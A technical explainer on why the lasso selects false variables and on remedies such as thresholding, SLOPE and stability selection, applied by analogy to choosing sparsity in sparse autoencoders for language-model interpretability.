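Strong correlations can make the lasso select a false variable first. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two uncorrelated true variables, with no noise, and a third variable has no effect but a correlation of 0.6 with each true variable. All three variables have length one. The third variable's inner product with the outcome is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, compared with 1 for each true variable. As $\lambda$ decreases, the third variable therefore enters at $\lambda = 1.2$, and the true variables enter at 0.7. The third variable then stays in the model until $\lambda$ reaches zero.

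The irrepresentable condition excludes such cases. When the true variables are uncorrelated and have positive effects, it requires the sum of each irrelevant variable's correlations with them to be less than 1 in absolute value. *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* (2018) describes the condition as necessary for the lasso to get the sign of every coefficient right with high probability.

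The lasso also needs enough data. Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* shows that, for independent Gaussian variables and strong enough effects, the lasso needs roughly $2k\log p$ observations to identify exactly the $k$ true variables among $p$ candidates. With 1,000 candidates, that is about 250 observations for 18 true variables and about 2,760 for 200.

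### The trade-off that no penalty can beat

Su, Bogdan and Candès (2017), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, studied what happens when true effects are too numerous for exact recovery. They chose conditions that should favour the lasso. All the variables are independent and Gaussian, so any correlation between them is due to chance. The number of observations $n$ and the number of variables $p$ both grow, with a fixed ratio $\delta = n/p$. A fixed fraction $\varepsilon$ of the variables have real effects. Two proportions describe the result at each $\lambda$:

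$$\text{FDP} = \frac{\text{irrelevant variables selected}}{\text{all variables selected}}, \qquad \text{TPP} = \frac{\text{true variables selected}}{\text{all true variables}}$$

FDP is the false discovery proportion and TPP the true positive proportion. Su and colleagues proved that, with probability approaching one, the lasso path never goes meaningfully below a boundary curve $q^*$. If the lasso has found a share $u$ of the true variables, its FDP is at least

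$$q^*(u) = \frac{2(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(-t)}{2(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(-t) + \varepsilon u}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $t$ is the number of standard deviations by which noise must move an irrelevant variable to get it selected. To find $t$, write $\phi$ for the normal density and let $A = (1+t^2)\Phi(-t) - t\phi(t)$. Then $t$ is the largest positive solution of

$$2(1-\varepsilon)A + \varepsilon(1+t^2) - \delta = \varepsilon(1-u)\,\frac{1+t^2-2A}{1-2\Phi(-t)}$$

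The bound holds for all values of $\lambda$ at once, except those very close to zero, so no rule for choosing $\lambda$ from the data can avoid it. The bound does not depend on the noise level or the strength of the effects, and it holds even when the data have no noise.

In their main simulation, Su and colleagues used 1,010 observations and 1,000 variables, of which 200 had a coefficient of 4, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The signal was so strong that ordinary least squares would almost certainly have ranked all 200 true variables at the top. Over 100 runs, the lasso found an average of only 32 true variables before the first irrelevant one entered. In every run, an irrelevant variable entered before the lasso had found 44% of the true ones. By the time it had found all of them, it had also selected at least 22 irrelevant ones, and the average false discovery proportion was 15%.

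For these sizes, the boundary formula gives a minimum FDP of about 2% when the lasso has found half the true variables, just under 10% at four-fifths and 15% when it has found them all. The run that Su and colleagues show in detail had an FDP of 8% at half. It was worse than the boundary because the boundary describes the best case, a mixture of very strong and very weak effects. *The Complete Lasso Tradeoff Diagram* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that effects of equal size, as in this simulation, are the worst case when there is no noise.

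When there are fewer observations than variables, the lasso may also miss some true variables whatever the penalty. With 0.3 observations per variable and 15% of variables having real effects, it can find at most 68% of the true variables. Wang and colleagues attribute this limit to irrelevant variables taking up some of the lasso's selections, which cannot outnumber the observations.

### Shrinkage as a source of noise

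The mistakes begin with chance correlations. In a sample of 1,010, two independent variables typically have a correlation of about ±0.03. Suppose 200 true variables each have an effect of size $M$. An irrelevant variable gets about $0.03M$ from each, with random signs, for a typical total of about $0.45M$ in either direction. Among 800 irrelevant variables, the largest total is around $1.5M$. A true variable has its own $M$ plus a similar random total, so only 25 to 30 of the 200 start out with a larger total than every irrelevant variable, close to the 32 in the simulation.

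After the lasso selects a true variable, it removes that variable's effect from the residual only gradually as $\lambda$ decreases. A variable that enters when $\lambda$ is close to $M$ gets a coefficient barely above zero, so nearly all of its effect remains unexplained. Su and colleagues call this remainder shrinkage noise. Irrelevant variables correlate with it by chance, some strongly enough to enter the model.

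A simplified version of their theory explains the 15%. Suppose the lasso has found all $k$ true variables, their effects are very large and the data have no noise. Each estimated coefficient then behaves like the true value plus random noise of standard deviation $\tau$, moved toward zero by a threshold $\theta$. A true variable's coefficient has a mean squared error of $\theta^2 + \tau^2$. Chance correlations spread these errors to all the other coefficients, where they are the only source of noise:

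$$\tau^2 = \frac{k}{n}\,(\theta^2 + \tau^2), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\theta}{\tau} = \sqrt{\frac{n}{k} - 1}$$

With 1,010 observations and 200 true variables, the threshold is 2.01 standard deviations. Noise exceeds it for 4.4% of the 800 irrelevant variables, so the lasso selects about 35 of them along with the 200 true ones, a false discovery proportion (FDP) of 15%. Lowering $\lambda$ does not help, because the threshold and the noise shrink by the same factor.

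Stronger effects do not help either. Without noise, multiplying every effect by ten multiplies every coefficient and every $\lambda$ on the path by ten, so the variables enter in the same order. Having more observations per true variable (a higher $n/k$) does help.

### More true variables, earlier mistakes

Su (2017), in *When Does the First Spurious Variable Get Selected by Sequential Regression Procedures?*, derived a formula for the position $T$ at which the first irrelevant variable enters. For strong, equal effects and independent variables, it is approximately

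$$\log T \approx \log k^* - \left(\sqrt{\frac{n}{2k}} - \sqrt{\log p}\right)^2, \qquad k^* = \frac{n}{2\log p}$$

$k^*$ is Wainwright's threshold rearranged. Once $k$ exceeds it, $T$ falls as $k$ rises. Su simulated 2,000 observations of 1,800 variables, with very large effects for the true ones. With up to about 140 true variables, nearly all of them entered before the first false one. Beyond that, the first mistake came earlier as the number of true variables rose. With 320 true variables, by the formula, it comes at about position 52. The same formula holds for forward stepwise regression and least angle regression, two other common methods of adding variables in sequence.

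Real variables are usually correlated, and this makes the problem worse. Su took the genetic data of 634 people with HIV, covering 463 locations in the virus's genome, and generated an artificial outcome from $k$ randomly chosen locations. The table compares the average position of the first irrelevant variable with the prediction for independent variables:

| True variables | HIV data | Prediction if independent |
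|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 | 11 |
| 25 | 15.4 | 26 |
| 40 | 10.3 | 41 |
| 70 | 5.5 | 45.7 |
| 100 | 3.7 | 31.8 |

With 100 true variables, the lasso typically made its first mistake after finding only two or three, even though their effects were enormous.

The lasso also makes mistakes when effects are few. Su and colleagues simulated 18 strong effects among 1,000 variables, with 250 observations. By the time the lasso had found all 18, its average FDP was 13.4%. With the noise removed, it recovered the exact model in 75% of runs, and its average FDP was 1.7%, almost exactly what the boundary formula gives. This is consistent with Wainwright's result, because 250 observations is right at the threshold for 18 effects. But in a sample of ordinary size, narrowly meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the lasso will exclude every false variable.

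### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use a lower $\lambda$ and then discard small coefficients. In the three-variable example, at $\lambda = 0.1$ the true variables have coefficients of 0.86 and the irrelevant one has 0.07, so a cutoff of 0.5 selects exactly the true variables, which no value of $\lambda$ could do alone. *On the sign recovery by LASSO, thresholded LASSO and thresholded Basis Pursuit* proves that this works for large effects under a weaker condition than irrepresentability. The condition is roughly that every other set of coefficients that fits the noiseless data has a larger sum of absolute values than the true set.

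*A Power Analysis for Model-X Knockoffs with ℓp-Regularized Statistics* (Weinstein, Su and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gain from adding a cutoff to the lasso, using 100 observations of 200 variables, 20 of which have strong effects. With the false discovery proportion (FDP) limited to 10%, the ordinary lasso found at most 45% of the true variables. The lasso with a cutoff, using a $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation, found 95%.

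Wang, Weng and Maleki (2017), in *Which bridge estimator is the best for variable selection?*, proved that in a wide range of cases, the best $\lambda$ to use before applying a cutoff is the one that estimates the coefficients most accurately, regardless of how many of the true variables the researcher wants to find. Cross-validation is therefore better used to choose this $\lambda$ than to choose the variables. They also found that when the data are very noisy, ridge regression with a cutoff does better than the lasso with a cutoff.

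But the right cutoff depends on the number and size of the true effects, which are unknown. Weinstein and colleagues set the cutoff by adding artificial variables known to be irrelevant and seeing how large their coefficients become. Stability selection instead runs the lasso on random subsamples and checks which variables it selects repeatedly.

Other remedies change the penalty. SLOPE ranks the coefficients by size and gives each rank its own penalty, with the highest for the largest coefficient:

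$$\arg\min_\beta \; \tfrac12\lVert Y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i |\beta|_{(i)}, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

*Characterizing the SLOPE Trade-off* (2021) shows that SLOPE can exceed the lasso's ceiling on the share of true variables found (TPP), which was 57% in one noiseless example with 300 observations, 1,000 variables and about 200 true effects. For any given problem, some sequence of penalties gives SLOPE a higher TPP, a lower share of false variables among those selected (FDP) and a smaller estimation error than the lasso. However, SLOPE still has a trade-off between TPP and FDP, and in some settings it finds every true variable only by keeping nearly all the variables. It also requires choosing a whole sequence of penalties instead of one.

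Since shrinkage causes the problem, a penalty that doesn't shrink large coefficients should avoid much of it. According to *Discussion* (2008), the L1 penalty already has the least bias of any convex penalty that can select variables, so reducing the bias further means giving up convexity and its guarantee that every local minimum is a global one. The minimax concave penalty, from *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* (2010), increases ever more slowly as a coefficient grows and then becomes flat, so a coefficient of 3 that the lasso would reduce to 2.5 can stay at 3. *Variable Selection with Second-Generation P-Values* (2020) notes that this method can recover the right variables without the irrepresentable condition, but the penalty that achieves this depends on the noise level.

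Instead of using the lasso penalty, one can penalise the number of variables directly. Su and colleagues proved that this separates true from irrelevant variables perfectly in their setting if the effects are equal, extremely large and fewer in number than the observations. But finding the best subset may require a search that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Empirical Bayes Variable Selection with Lasso Statistics in the AMP Framework* (2026) points out that no procedure should be expected to recover the exact set of true variables from a finite sample of noisy data.

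A researcher can detect one kind of bad penalty without knowing the true mechanism. *The Lasso error is bounded iff its active set size is bounded* (2025) considers problems with at least as many variables as observations and does not assume sparse effects. It proves that the lasso's estimation error stays bounded exactly when the number of selected variables stays well below the number of observations. A lasso that selects 290 variables with 300 observations is therefore suspect, but one that selects 100 could still have chosen many wrong ones.

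### From the lasso to autoencoders

These results apply most directly to LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model and can use the lasso to choose that model's inputs. They apply to sparse autoencoders only by analogy. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes an L1 autoencoder's encoder as a fast approximation to the lasso. In that lasso problem, the activation on one token is the outcome, the latents are the candidate variables, and each dimension of the activation is one observation.

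A Gemma-2-2b activation gives 2,304 observations for a dictionary of 65,536 candidates, so $n/(2\log p)$ is about 104. If the dictionary were correct and its directions were random, we would expect the lasso to start selecting wrong latents early once more than about 104 features were active. Nobody has proved this for a trained autoencoder, whose directions are not random. The problem would also be milder if the features had very unequal strengths.

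Chaudhry and colleagues argue that large dictionaries necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition. This is too strong as a general claim, since Wainwright's result covers cases with more variables than observations, but it is plausible for dictionaries in which many latents point in similar directions. Their synthetic data had 256 dimensions and 1,024 features, with 16 of them active at a time, just below the turning point of about 18. Every design they tested worked reasonably well when the feature directions were uncorrelated, but TopK lost over 95% of its latents at typical sparsity levels when the directions overlapped heavily.

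Chaudhry and colleagues also tried the adaptive lasso, which reduces the penalty on latents that are already strongly active. With uncorrelated directions, it settled near the true number of active features (the true L0) whatever penalty they set. They consider this a drawback because they treat sparsity as a choice that balances interpretability against reconstruction. It would be a great advantage for someone trying to estimate the true L0, but the method often collapsed when directions overlapped heavily.

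Experiments confirm that L1 autoencoders shrink their latents. Gao and colleagues fixed which latents were active and adjusted only their strengths to improve the reconstruction. The strengths tended to rise in L1 autoencoders but not in TopK ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports a small synthetic replication in which the strengths rose 22.5% for L1 and barely changed for TopK. The adjustment closed 91% of the gap in reconstruction error between L1 and TopK in Bal's experiment, but only part of it in the larger autoencoders that Gao and colleagues tested.

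Shrinkage noise should also make the wrong latents fire, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gao and colleagues described latents with short text patterns and found that the patterns covered over 1.5 times as much of the firing in TopK autoencoders as in L1 ones, with slightly lower precision. They think this is because TopK latents fire spuriously less often. That would fit the lasso theory, but the two designs also learn different dictionaries, which could explain the result instead.

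TopK avoids shrinkage but may still confuse features because of chance correlations. Su and colleagues show that marginal regression, which ranks each variable by its own link to the outcome without shrinkage, also mixes true and irrelevant variables when there are many effects. A TopK encoder similarly scores every latent in one step and keeps the highest, but its weights are trained, so it may learn to cancel some of the interference from these correlations.

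The biggest difference is that the lasso takes its variables as given, while an autoencoder has to learn them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to separate learning the variables from selecting among them. A lasso solver given the true dictionary recovered the active features almost perfectly, even in combinations absent from the training data. The solver fell short when given a dictionary learned by an autoencoder, because many of the learned directions were badly wrong. The evidence from a real model is less clear. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) cites an experiment on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, in which a better method of choosing latents made the latents more selective for particular concepts.

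## How does stability selection set the amount of sparsity?

The best lasso penalty depends on the noise level and the number of true effects, and researchers usually know neither. With stability selection, they instead choose how many false variables to accept. Meinshausen and Bühlmann designed it to be added to existing methods, so it works with the lasso, stepwise regression or any other method that returns a list of variables.

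The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the observations, without replacement.
2. Run the selector on that half over a range of penalties, and record which variables it selects at each one.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times in all. A variable's selection probability at a given penalty is the share of halves in which the selector chose it.
4. Keep every variable whose selection probability reaches a cutoff $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9, at one or more of the penalties.

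The final list may differ from the lasso's list at every penalty. When there are more variables than observations, 100 half-samples take about three times as much computing as ten-fold cross-validation.

### The bound on false selections

Let $V$ be the number of irrelevant variables in the final list and $p$ the number of candidates. Let $q$ be the average number of different variables that the selector picks anywhere in the range of penalties on one half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

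$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

The bound assumes that the selector treats all irrelevant variables alike, so that swapping their labels would change nothing (exchangeability). It also assumes that the selector is at least as good as random guessing at picking true variables.

Under these assumptions, the selector picks a given irrelevant variable on a half-sample with probability at most $q/p$. The two halves of a random split share no observations, so the chance of picking the variable in both is at most $(q/p)^2$. If the selector picks it in 90% of all half-samples, the other 10% can affect at most 20% of the splits, so the variable is picked in both halves of at least 80% of them. The share of splits where this happens averages at most $(q/p)^2$, so it reaches 0.8 with probability at most $(q/p)^2/0.8$. Adding this up over at most $p$ irrelevant variables gives the bound.

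With 4,088 candidates, a cutoff of 0.9 and one tolerated error, $q^2$ can be at most 0.8 × 4,088 ≈ 3,270, so $q$ can be at most 57. On each half-sample, the researcher lowers the penalty until 57 variables have entered the model. With a cutoff of 0.6, the limit is 28 variables.

Exchangeability probably fails in most real data, because some irrelevant variables correlate with the true ones more than others do. Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real sets of genetic variables with artificial outcomes. The number of false selections stayed close to the intended 2.5, although the formula gives a looser limit of 4 for the settings they reported. Stability selection found nearly as many true variables as cross-validation and far fewer false ones.

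### The vitamin data

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's best-known example uses the vitamin data from earlier. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production, then shuffled the other 4,082 genes across the 115 samples, using the same shuffle for each gene to preserve the correlations among them.

On the ordinary lasso path, three of the six unshuffled genes stood out, and any penalty low enough to include all six also let in many shuffled ones. Ranking genes by selection probability put four unshuffled genes at the top. With a randomised version of the lasso, all six ranked above every shuffled gene.

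This test used one shuffle of one dataset. It also checks only whether a method can reject noise, since nobody knows whether the six genes affect vitamin production.

### Adding randomness to the penalties

Subsampling alone cannot stop the lasso from selecting the irrelevant variable in the earlier three-variable example, where that variable has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the two true ones. The lasso selects it at every penalty below 1.2, and will do so on nearly every half-sample because subsampling leaves the correlations largely intact.

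The randomised lasso gives each variable its own penalty, drawn at random between $\lambda$ and $\lambda/\alpha$ on each run, where $\alpha$ is typically between 0.2 and 0.8. If each variable's penalty in the three-variable example doubles with probability one half, there are eight equally likely combinations. The lasso leaves out the irrelevant variable in the three combinations where its penalty doubles and at least one true variable's does not, so its selection probability falls from 1 to 5/8. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the lasso still selects both true variables in all eight combinations, so a cutoff of 0.9 keeps them and excludes the irrelevant one.

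Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that stability selection with the randomised lasso can find the right variables even when the irrepresentable condition fails. If the penalty is higher than necessary, the method may miss true variables, but with high probability it will not add false ones.

### Complementary pairs

Strictly, the original bound applies only to an average over every possible half-sample, which is far too many to run. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, solved this by running the selector on both halves of each random split. They recommend 50 splits, but their bound holds even for one and requires no assumptions about the selector.

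In exchange, the bound limits how many variables with a *low selection probability* are kept, rather than how many irrelevant ones are. By default, low means no higher than the average, $q/p$. If a selector picks 50 of 1,000 variables, the bound covers those it picks at most 5% of the time. With a cutoff of 0.6, stability selection keeps at most a quarter as many of these variables as a single run on half the data would. The bound doesn't cover an irrelevant variable that the selector picks in most half-samples.

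Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound by assuming that the distribution of selection frequencies tails off smoothly, as it did in their simulations. This allows a lower cutoff for the same error limit. On 62 colon tissue samples with 1,908 genes, they limited the expected number of low-probability selections to 0.1. With the tighter bound, the average number of genes selected rose from 0.5 to 2.3, and the error in telling cancerous from normal tissue fell from 28% to 17%.

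Their simulations suggest that stability selection mainly helps by controlling errors rather than by ranking variables better. A lasso with the ideal penalty, which nobody could know in practice, did about as well as stability selection with the ideal cutoff.

The bound also needs many candidates to be useful. *SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies complementary pairs to models of nucleotide sequences, describes the bound as informative when there are hundreds of candidates. With 30 candidates, a selector that picks 10, and a cutoff of 0.75, the bound allows 6.7 false selections.

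### Integrated paths

Stability selection often selects very few variables. In *Integrated Path Stability Selection*, Melikechi and Miller (2024) simulated data with 20 true variables among 1,000. Stability selection usually made no false selections, even when its target allowed some, but it found few of the true variables. The cross-validated lasso found about 14 true variables but also selected more than 50 false ones.

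Melikechi and Miller attribute the short lists to loose bounds, which overestimate the number of errors. Their method replaces the highest selection probability with an average over the range of penalties. If $\Pi_j(\lambda)$ is the selection probability of variable $j$, its score is the average of

$$\bigl(2\,\Pi_j(\lambda) - 1\bigr)^m$$

with $m$ equal to 2 or 3, counting any selection probability below 0.5 as zero. With $m = 2$ and many half-samples, the bound depends on $q^4/p^3$ instead of $q^2/p$. For 50 selections from 1,000 variables, that is 0.006 instead of 2.5. The scores are smaller too, but the researcher can lower the cutoff much further. The only number left to choose is the acceptable number (or share) of false selections.

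The table compares the methods on a simulation with 15 true variables among 200, on 125 proteins from prostate cancer patients, and on the colon data:

| Method | True variables found | Prostate proteins selected | Colon genes selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bound | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Shah and Samworth, weaker shape assumption | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Shah and Samworth, stronger shape assumption | 3 | 5 | 7 |
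| Integrated, $m = 2$ | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Integrated, $m = 3$ | 8 | 10 | 16 |

The target number of false selections was 1 in the first two comparisons and 0.5 in the third. In the simulation, the integrated method with $m = 3$ made one false selection and the others made none. For the two cancers, the true lists of relevant proteins and genes are unknown. Melikechi and Miller found published links to cancer for all the proteins and genes their method selected, but this is weak support, because researchers have linked so many genes to cancer.

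The tighter bound also needs the stronger assumption that the selector rarely picks an irrelevant variable in both halves of two or three different splits. But all the splits reuse the same observations, so one chance correlation can affect many of them.

### Choosing one penalty by its stability

Stability can also be used to choose a single penalty. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, use a measure of how well the lists from different half-samples agree:

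$$\hat\Phi = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_j s_j^2}{\frac{q}{p}\left(1 - \frac{q}{p}\right)}$$

Here $s_j^2$ is the variance, across half-samples at one penalty, of an indicator that is 1 when variable $j$ is selected and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is the average number of variables selected at that penalty. The measure is 1 if every list of selected variables is the same and about 0 if the lists are random. Suppose the lasso selects ten of 1,000 variables on average. If it selects the same five in every half-sample and each of ten others in half of them, $\hat\Phi$ is about 0.75.

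Nouraie and Muller choose the smallest penalty at which the stability $\hat\Phi$ reaches 0.75, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. They then apply the usual cutoff to the selection probabilities at that penalty. If stability never reaches 0.75, they choose the smallest penalty whose stability is within one standard deviation of the highest value.

They needed this fallback on both of their real datasets. On a version of the vitamin data with 71 samples and no shuffling, stability at the fallback penalty settled slightly above 0.2 after about 200 half-samples, and the most frequently selected gene appeared in only 61% of them. On gene data from 120 rats, stability was about 0.15. A real dataset may therefore have no penalty that gives a stable list, even when the same method separates a few genes from shuffled noise.

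StARS, an earlier method, also chooses one penalty. *Stability Approach to Regularization Selection (StARS) for High Dimensional Graphical Models* (Liu, Roeder and Wasserman, 2010) introduced it for graphs in which an edge means that two variables, such as two genes, remain related after accounting for all the others. StARS starts with a penalty so high that the graph is empty and lowers it until graphs from different subsamples begin to differ. If an edge appears in a share $\theta$ of subsamples, two random subsamples differ on that edge $2\theta(1-\theta)$ of the time. StARS averages this over all possible edges and stops lowering the penalty before the average exceeds 0.05. It has to start from the empty graph because very dense graphs also differ little between subsamples.

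Liu and colleagues want the least regularisation that still gives a replicable graph, and they accept extra edges to avoid missing true ones. A follow-up experiment can rule out a false link between two genes, but researchers may never test a link that is missing from the graph. Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead limit false selections and accept missing some true variables. Someone auditing a model for hidden mechanisms has reason to prefer the approach of Liu and colleagues.

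In a simulation with 400 observations of 100 variables, StARS found 87% of the true edges, and 64% of the edges it selected were true. Cross-validation found every true edge, but only 14% of the edges it selected were true. StARS aims to include every true edge, but its guarantee of doing so applies only as the sample grows without limit. With 800 observations of 40 variables, a standard criterion called BIC did better than StARS on both measures.

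The 0.05 limit is also too lenient for very sparse problems. A procedure that picked 2.5% of edges at random would have an average disagreement of 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 ≈ 0.049, so it would pass. The measure that Nouraie and Muller use corrects for chance and would be near zero here. On half-samples of the 115-sample vitamin data, the lasso can select at most 57 of the 4,088 genes at any penalty, so the average disagreement can't exceed 0.03 and every penalty would pass the 0.05 limit.

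### Correlated variables split the vote

In the earlier example of factory orders and factory employment, the lasso tends to select only one of the two, and which one varies between half-samples. If it selects each half the time, stability selection with a cutoff of 0.6 drops both, even though the lasso selected one of them in every half-sample.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this can happen. In their setting, the outcome depends on an important unobserved variable and a weaker observed one, and the data include two close proxies for the unobserved variable. As the sample grows, each proxy's selection probability tends to 1/2, while the weaker variable's tends to 1. In their simulation with ten proxies, each with a correlation of 0.9 with the unobserved variable, many of the weaker variables ranked above the proxies, and for most model sizes stability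 selection predicted less well than the lasso alone.

Their remedy is to group similar variables into clusters and count how often the lasso selects at least one member. In the factory example, the cluster would have a selection probability of 1. The earlier error bounds still hold, but for clusters instead of individual variables. Researchers have to supply the clusters or estimate them from the data, which means deciding how similar two variables must be to belong together. The result also shows only that something in the cluster matters, not which member.

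### Weak effects drop out

The original bound on errors also limits the length of the list. The selector picks $q$ variables per half-sample on average, so the selection probabilities add up to at most $q$, and at most $q/\pi$ variables can reach the cutoff $\pi$. With 4,088 candidates, one tolerated error and a cutoff of 0.9, the final list can have at most 63 variables, even if more of them matter.

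A dense signal can even produce an empty list. Suppose that 200 genes have equal effects and the selector never picks an irrelevant one. It picks 57 of the 200 in each half-sample, so each gene appears in about 29% of half-samples and none passes the cutoff. A short list is therefore poor evidence that few variables matter.

Geneticists have linked 12,111 variants to height, out of roughly 1.2 million candidates. With the same cutoff and one tolerated error, stability selection could return at most about 1,090 variants. Tolerating 100 errors would raise the limit to about 10,900. Tighter bounds allow longer lists, but weak effects remain hard to detect. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's theorem for the randomised lasso, the smallest effect that the method is sure to find at a given penalty grows with the number of true variables to the power 1.5, so doubling that number makes the smallest effect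 2.8 times as large.

Strict stability rules have a similar drawback in language-model circuits. *CIRCUS* (2026) kept only the 625 connections (2.5%) that survived all 25 settings of a pruning method, but about 6,200 less stable connections carried 45% of the total influence. *Certified Circuits* (2026) randomly deletes examples from the dataset and abstains on any component that is neither included nor excluded consistently enough, rather than treating every unstable component as absent.

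### Stable mistakes

A method can also make the same mistake on every half-sample. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), a review, gives the example of a linear model that fits the data badly, where the lasso may repeatedly select the same unimportant variables. The review concludes that stability is necessary for a reliable discovery but not sufficient.

Correlations can lead the lasso to select irrelevant variables in many subsamples, even when the linear model is right. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2026), in *2D Stability Selection*, simulated 1,000 variables, including one with a strong effect and four with weak effects. Ten irrelevant variables were correlated with these five strongly enough to violate the irrepresentable condition. The lasso selected each of these ten in 47% of half-samples on average, compared with 56% for each of the four weak variables. A larger sample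 may not help, because the lasso can select such irrelevant variables at any sample size when the condition fails.

Nouraie and colleagues added random noise to the variables before each fit. A moderate amount reduced the ten irrelevant variables' selection probability to 9%, and at slightly lower noise levels the weak true variables were still selected with probabilities between 54% and 62%. Too much noise removed the true variables as well. On average, the noise acts like a ridge penalty. An elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, also excluded the irrelevant variables without added noise. The improvement therefore came from changing the selector, and more resampling with the original lasso would not have produced it.

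Sparse autoencoders could also repeat the same mistakes across half-samples. When L0 is too low, mixing correlated features lowers the reconstruction error, so an autoencoder trained on a different half of the text would probably learn similar mixtures. Selection probabilities are also harder to define for latents than for genes. A gene is the same variable in every half-sample, but latent 12 in one autoencoder may be unrelated to latent 12 in another, so researchers have to match latents by direction before they can count how often one reappears.

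## Do features that recur across training runs point to the right sparsity?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. On one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared only about 30% of them.

A wrong latent can recur across training runs, and how often latents recur also depends on how the autoencoders are trained. So if a researcher trains several autoencoders at each sparsity level, the level where the most latents recur may not be the right one.

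### How much two runs share

Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one run with exactly one latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a latent as shared if pairing by encoder directions and pairing by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Directions up to about 46 degrees apart can meet that threshold.

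On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. Training more autoencoders raised the share of latents with a counterpart in another run, but only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could use that description to predict fairly accurately when it would fire. Its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. So a single run can miss interpretable latents that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the model's features.

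### Reappearance probability

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active per token. For every latent $i$ in one run, they estimated the reappearance probability as the share of the other 95 runs that contained a close match:

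$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Bigl\{\max_j \cos\bigl(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\bigr) \ge 0.7\Bigr\}$$

Here $e_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$, and $e_j^{(s)}$ is that of latent $j$ in run $s$. The average reappearance probability was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. They then compared sparsity levels and autoencoder designs:

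| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 56.0% | 8.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

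For TopK, every increase in $k$ improved the reconstruction and reduced the share of features that recurred across training runs. Explained variance was therefore highest at the largest $k$ tested and stability was highest at the smallest, so neither measure has a peak in between that could indicate the right sparsity.

The autoencoder's design affects stability as much as its sparsity does. L1 autoencoders were the most stable, but with 91 active latents they explained slightly less variance than TopK did with 32. The share of JumpReLU latents that were stable barely changed between 29 and 93 active latents. When both explained 0.902 of the variance, JumpReLU's share of stable latents was ten percentage points higher than TopK's.

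Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much sharper drop in stability at high $k$. They trained three TopK autoencoders at each sparsity level on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 latents each. The share of stable latents was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Only 21% of latents were live at $k = 256$, meaning they fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. But inactive latents don't fully explain the drop, because only about 16% of the live ones were stable.

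Lim and colleagues' figures are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2 because their test for stability is looser. They use three runs and call a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other two runs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.8 would pass that test 64% of the time, but it would fall well short of the 0.95 required in the larger study.

### Training data and weight penalties

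A low rate of recurrence can also mean that the autoencoders have seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on small samples of activations and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference under the strict test, which uses both encoder and decoder directions:

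| Training tokens | BatchTopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

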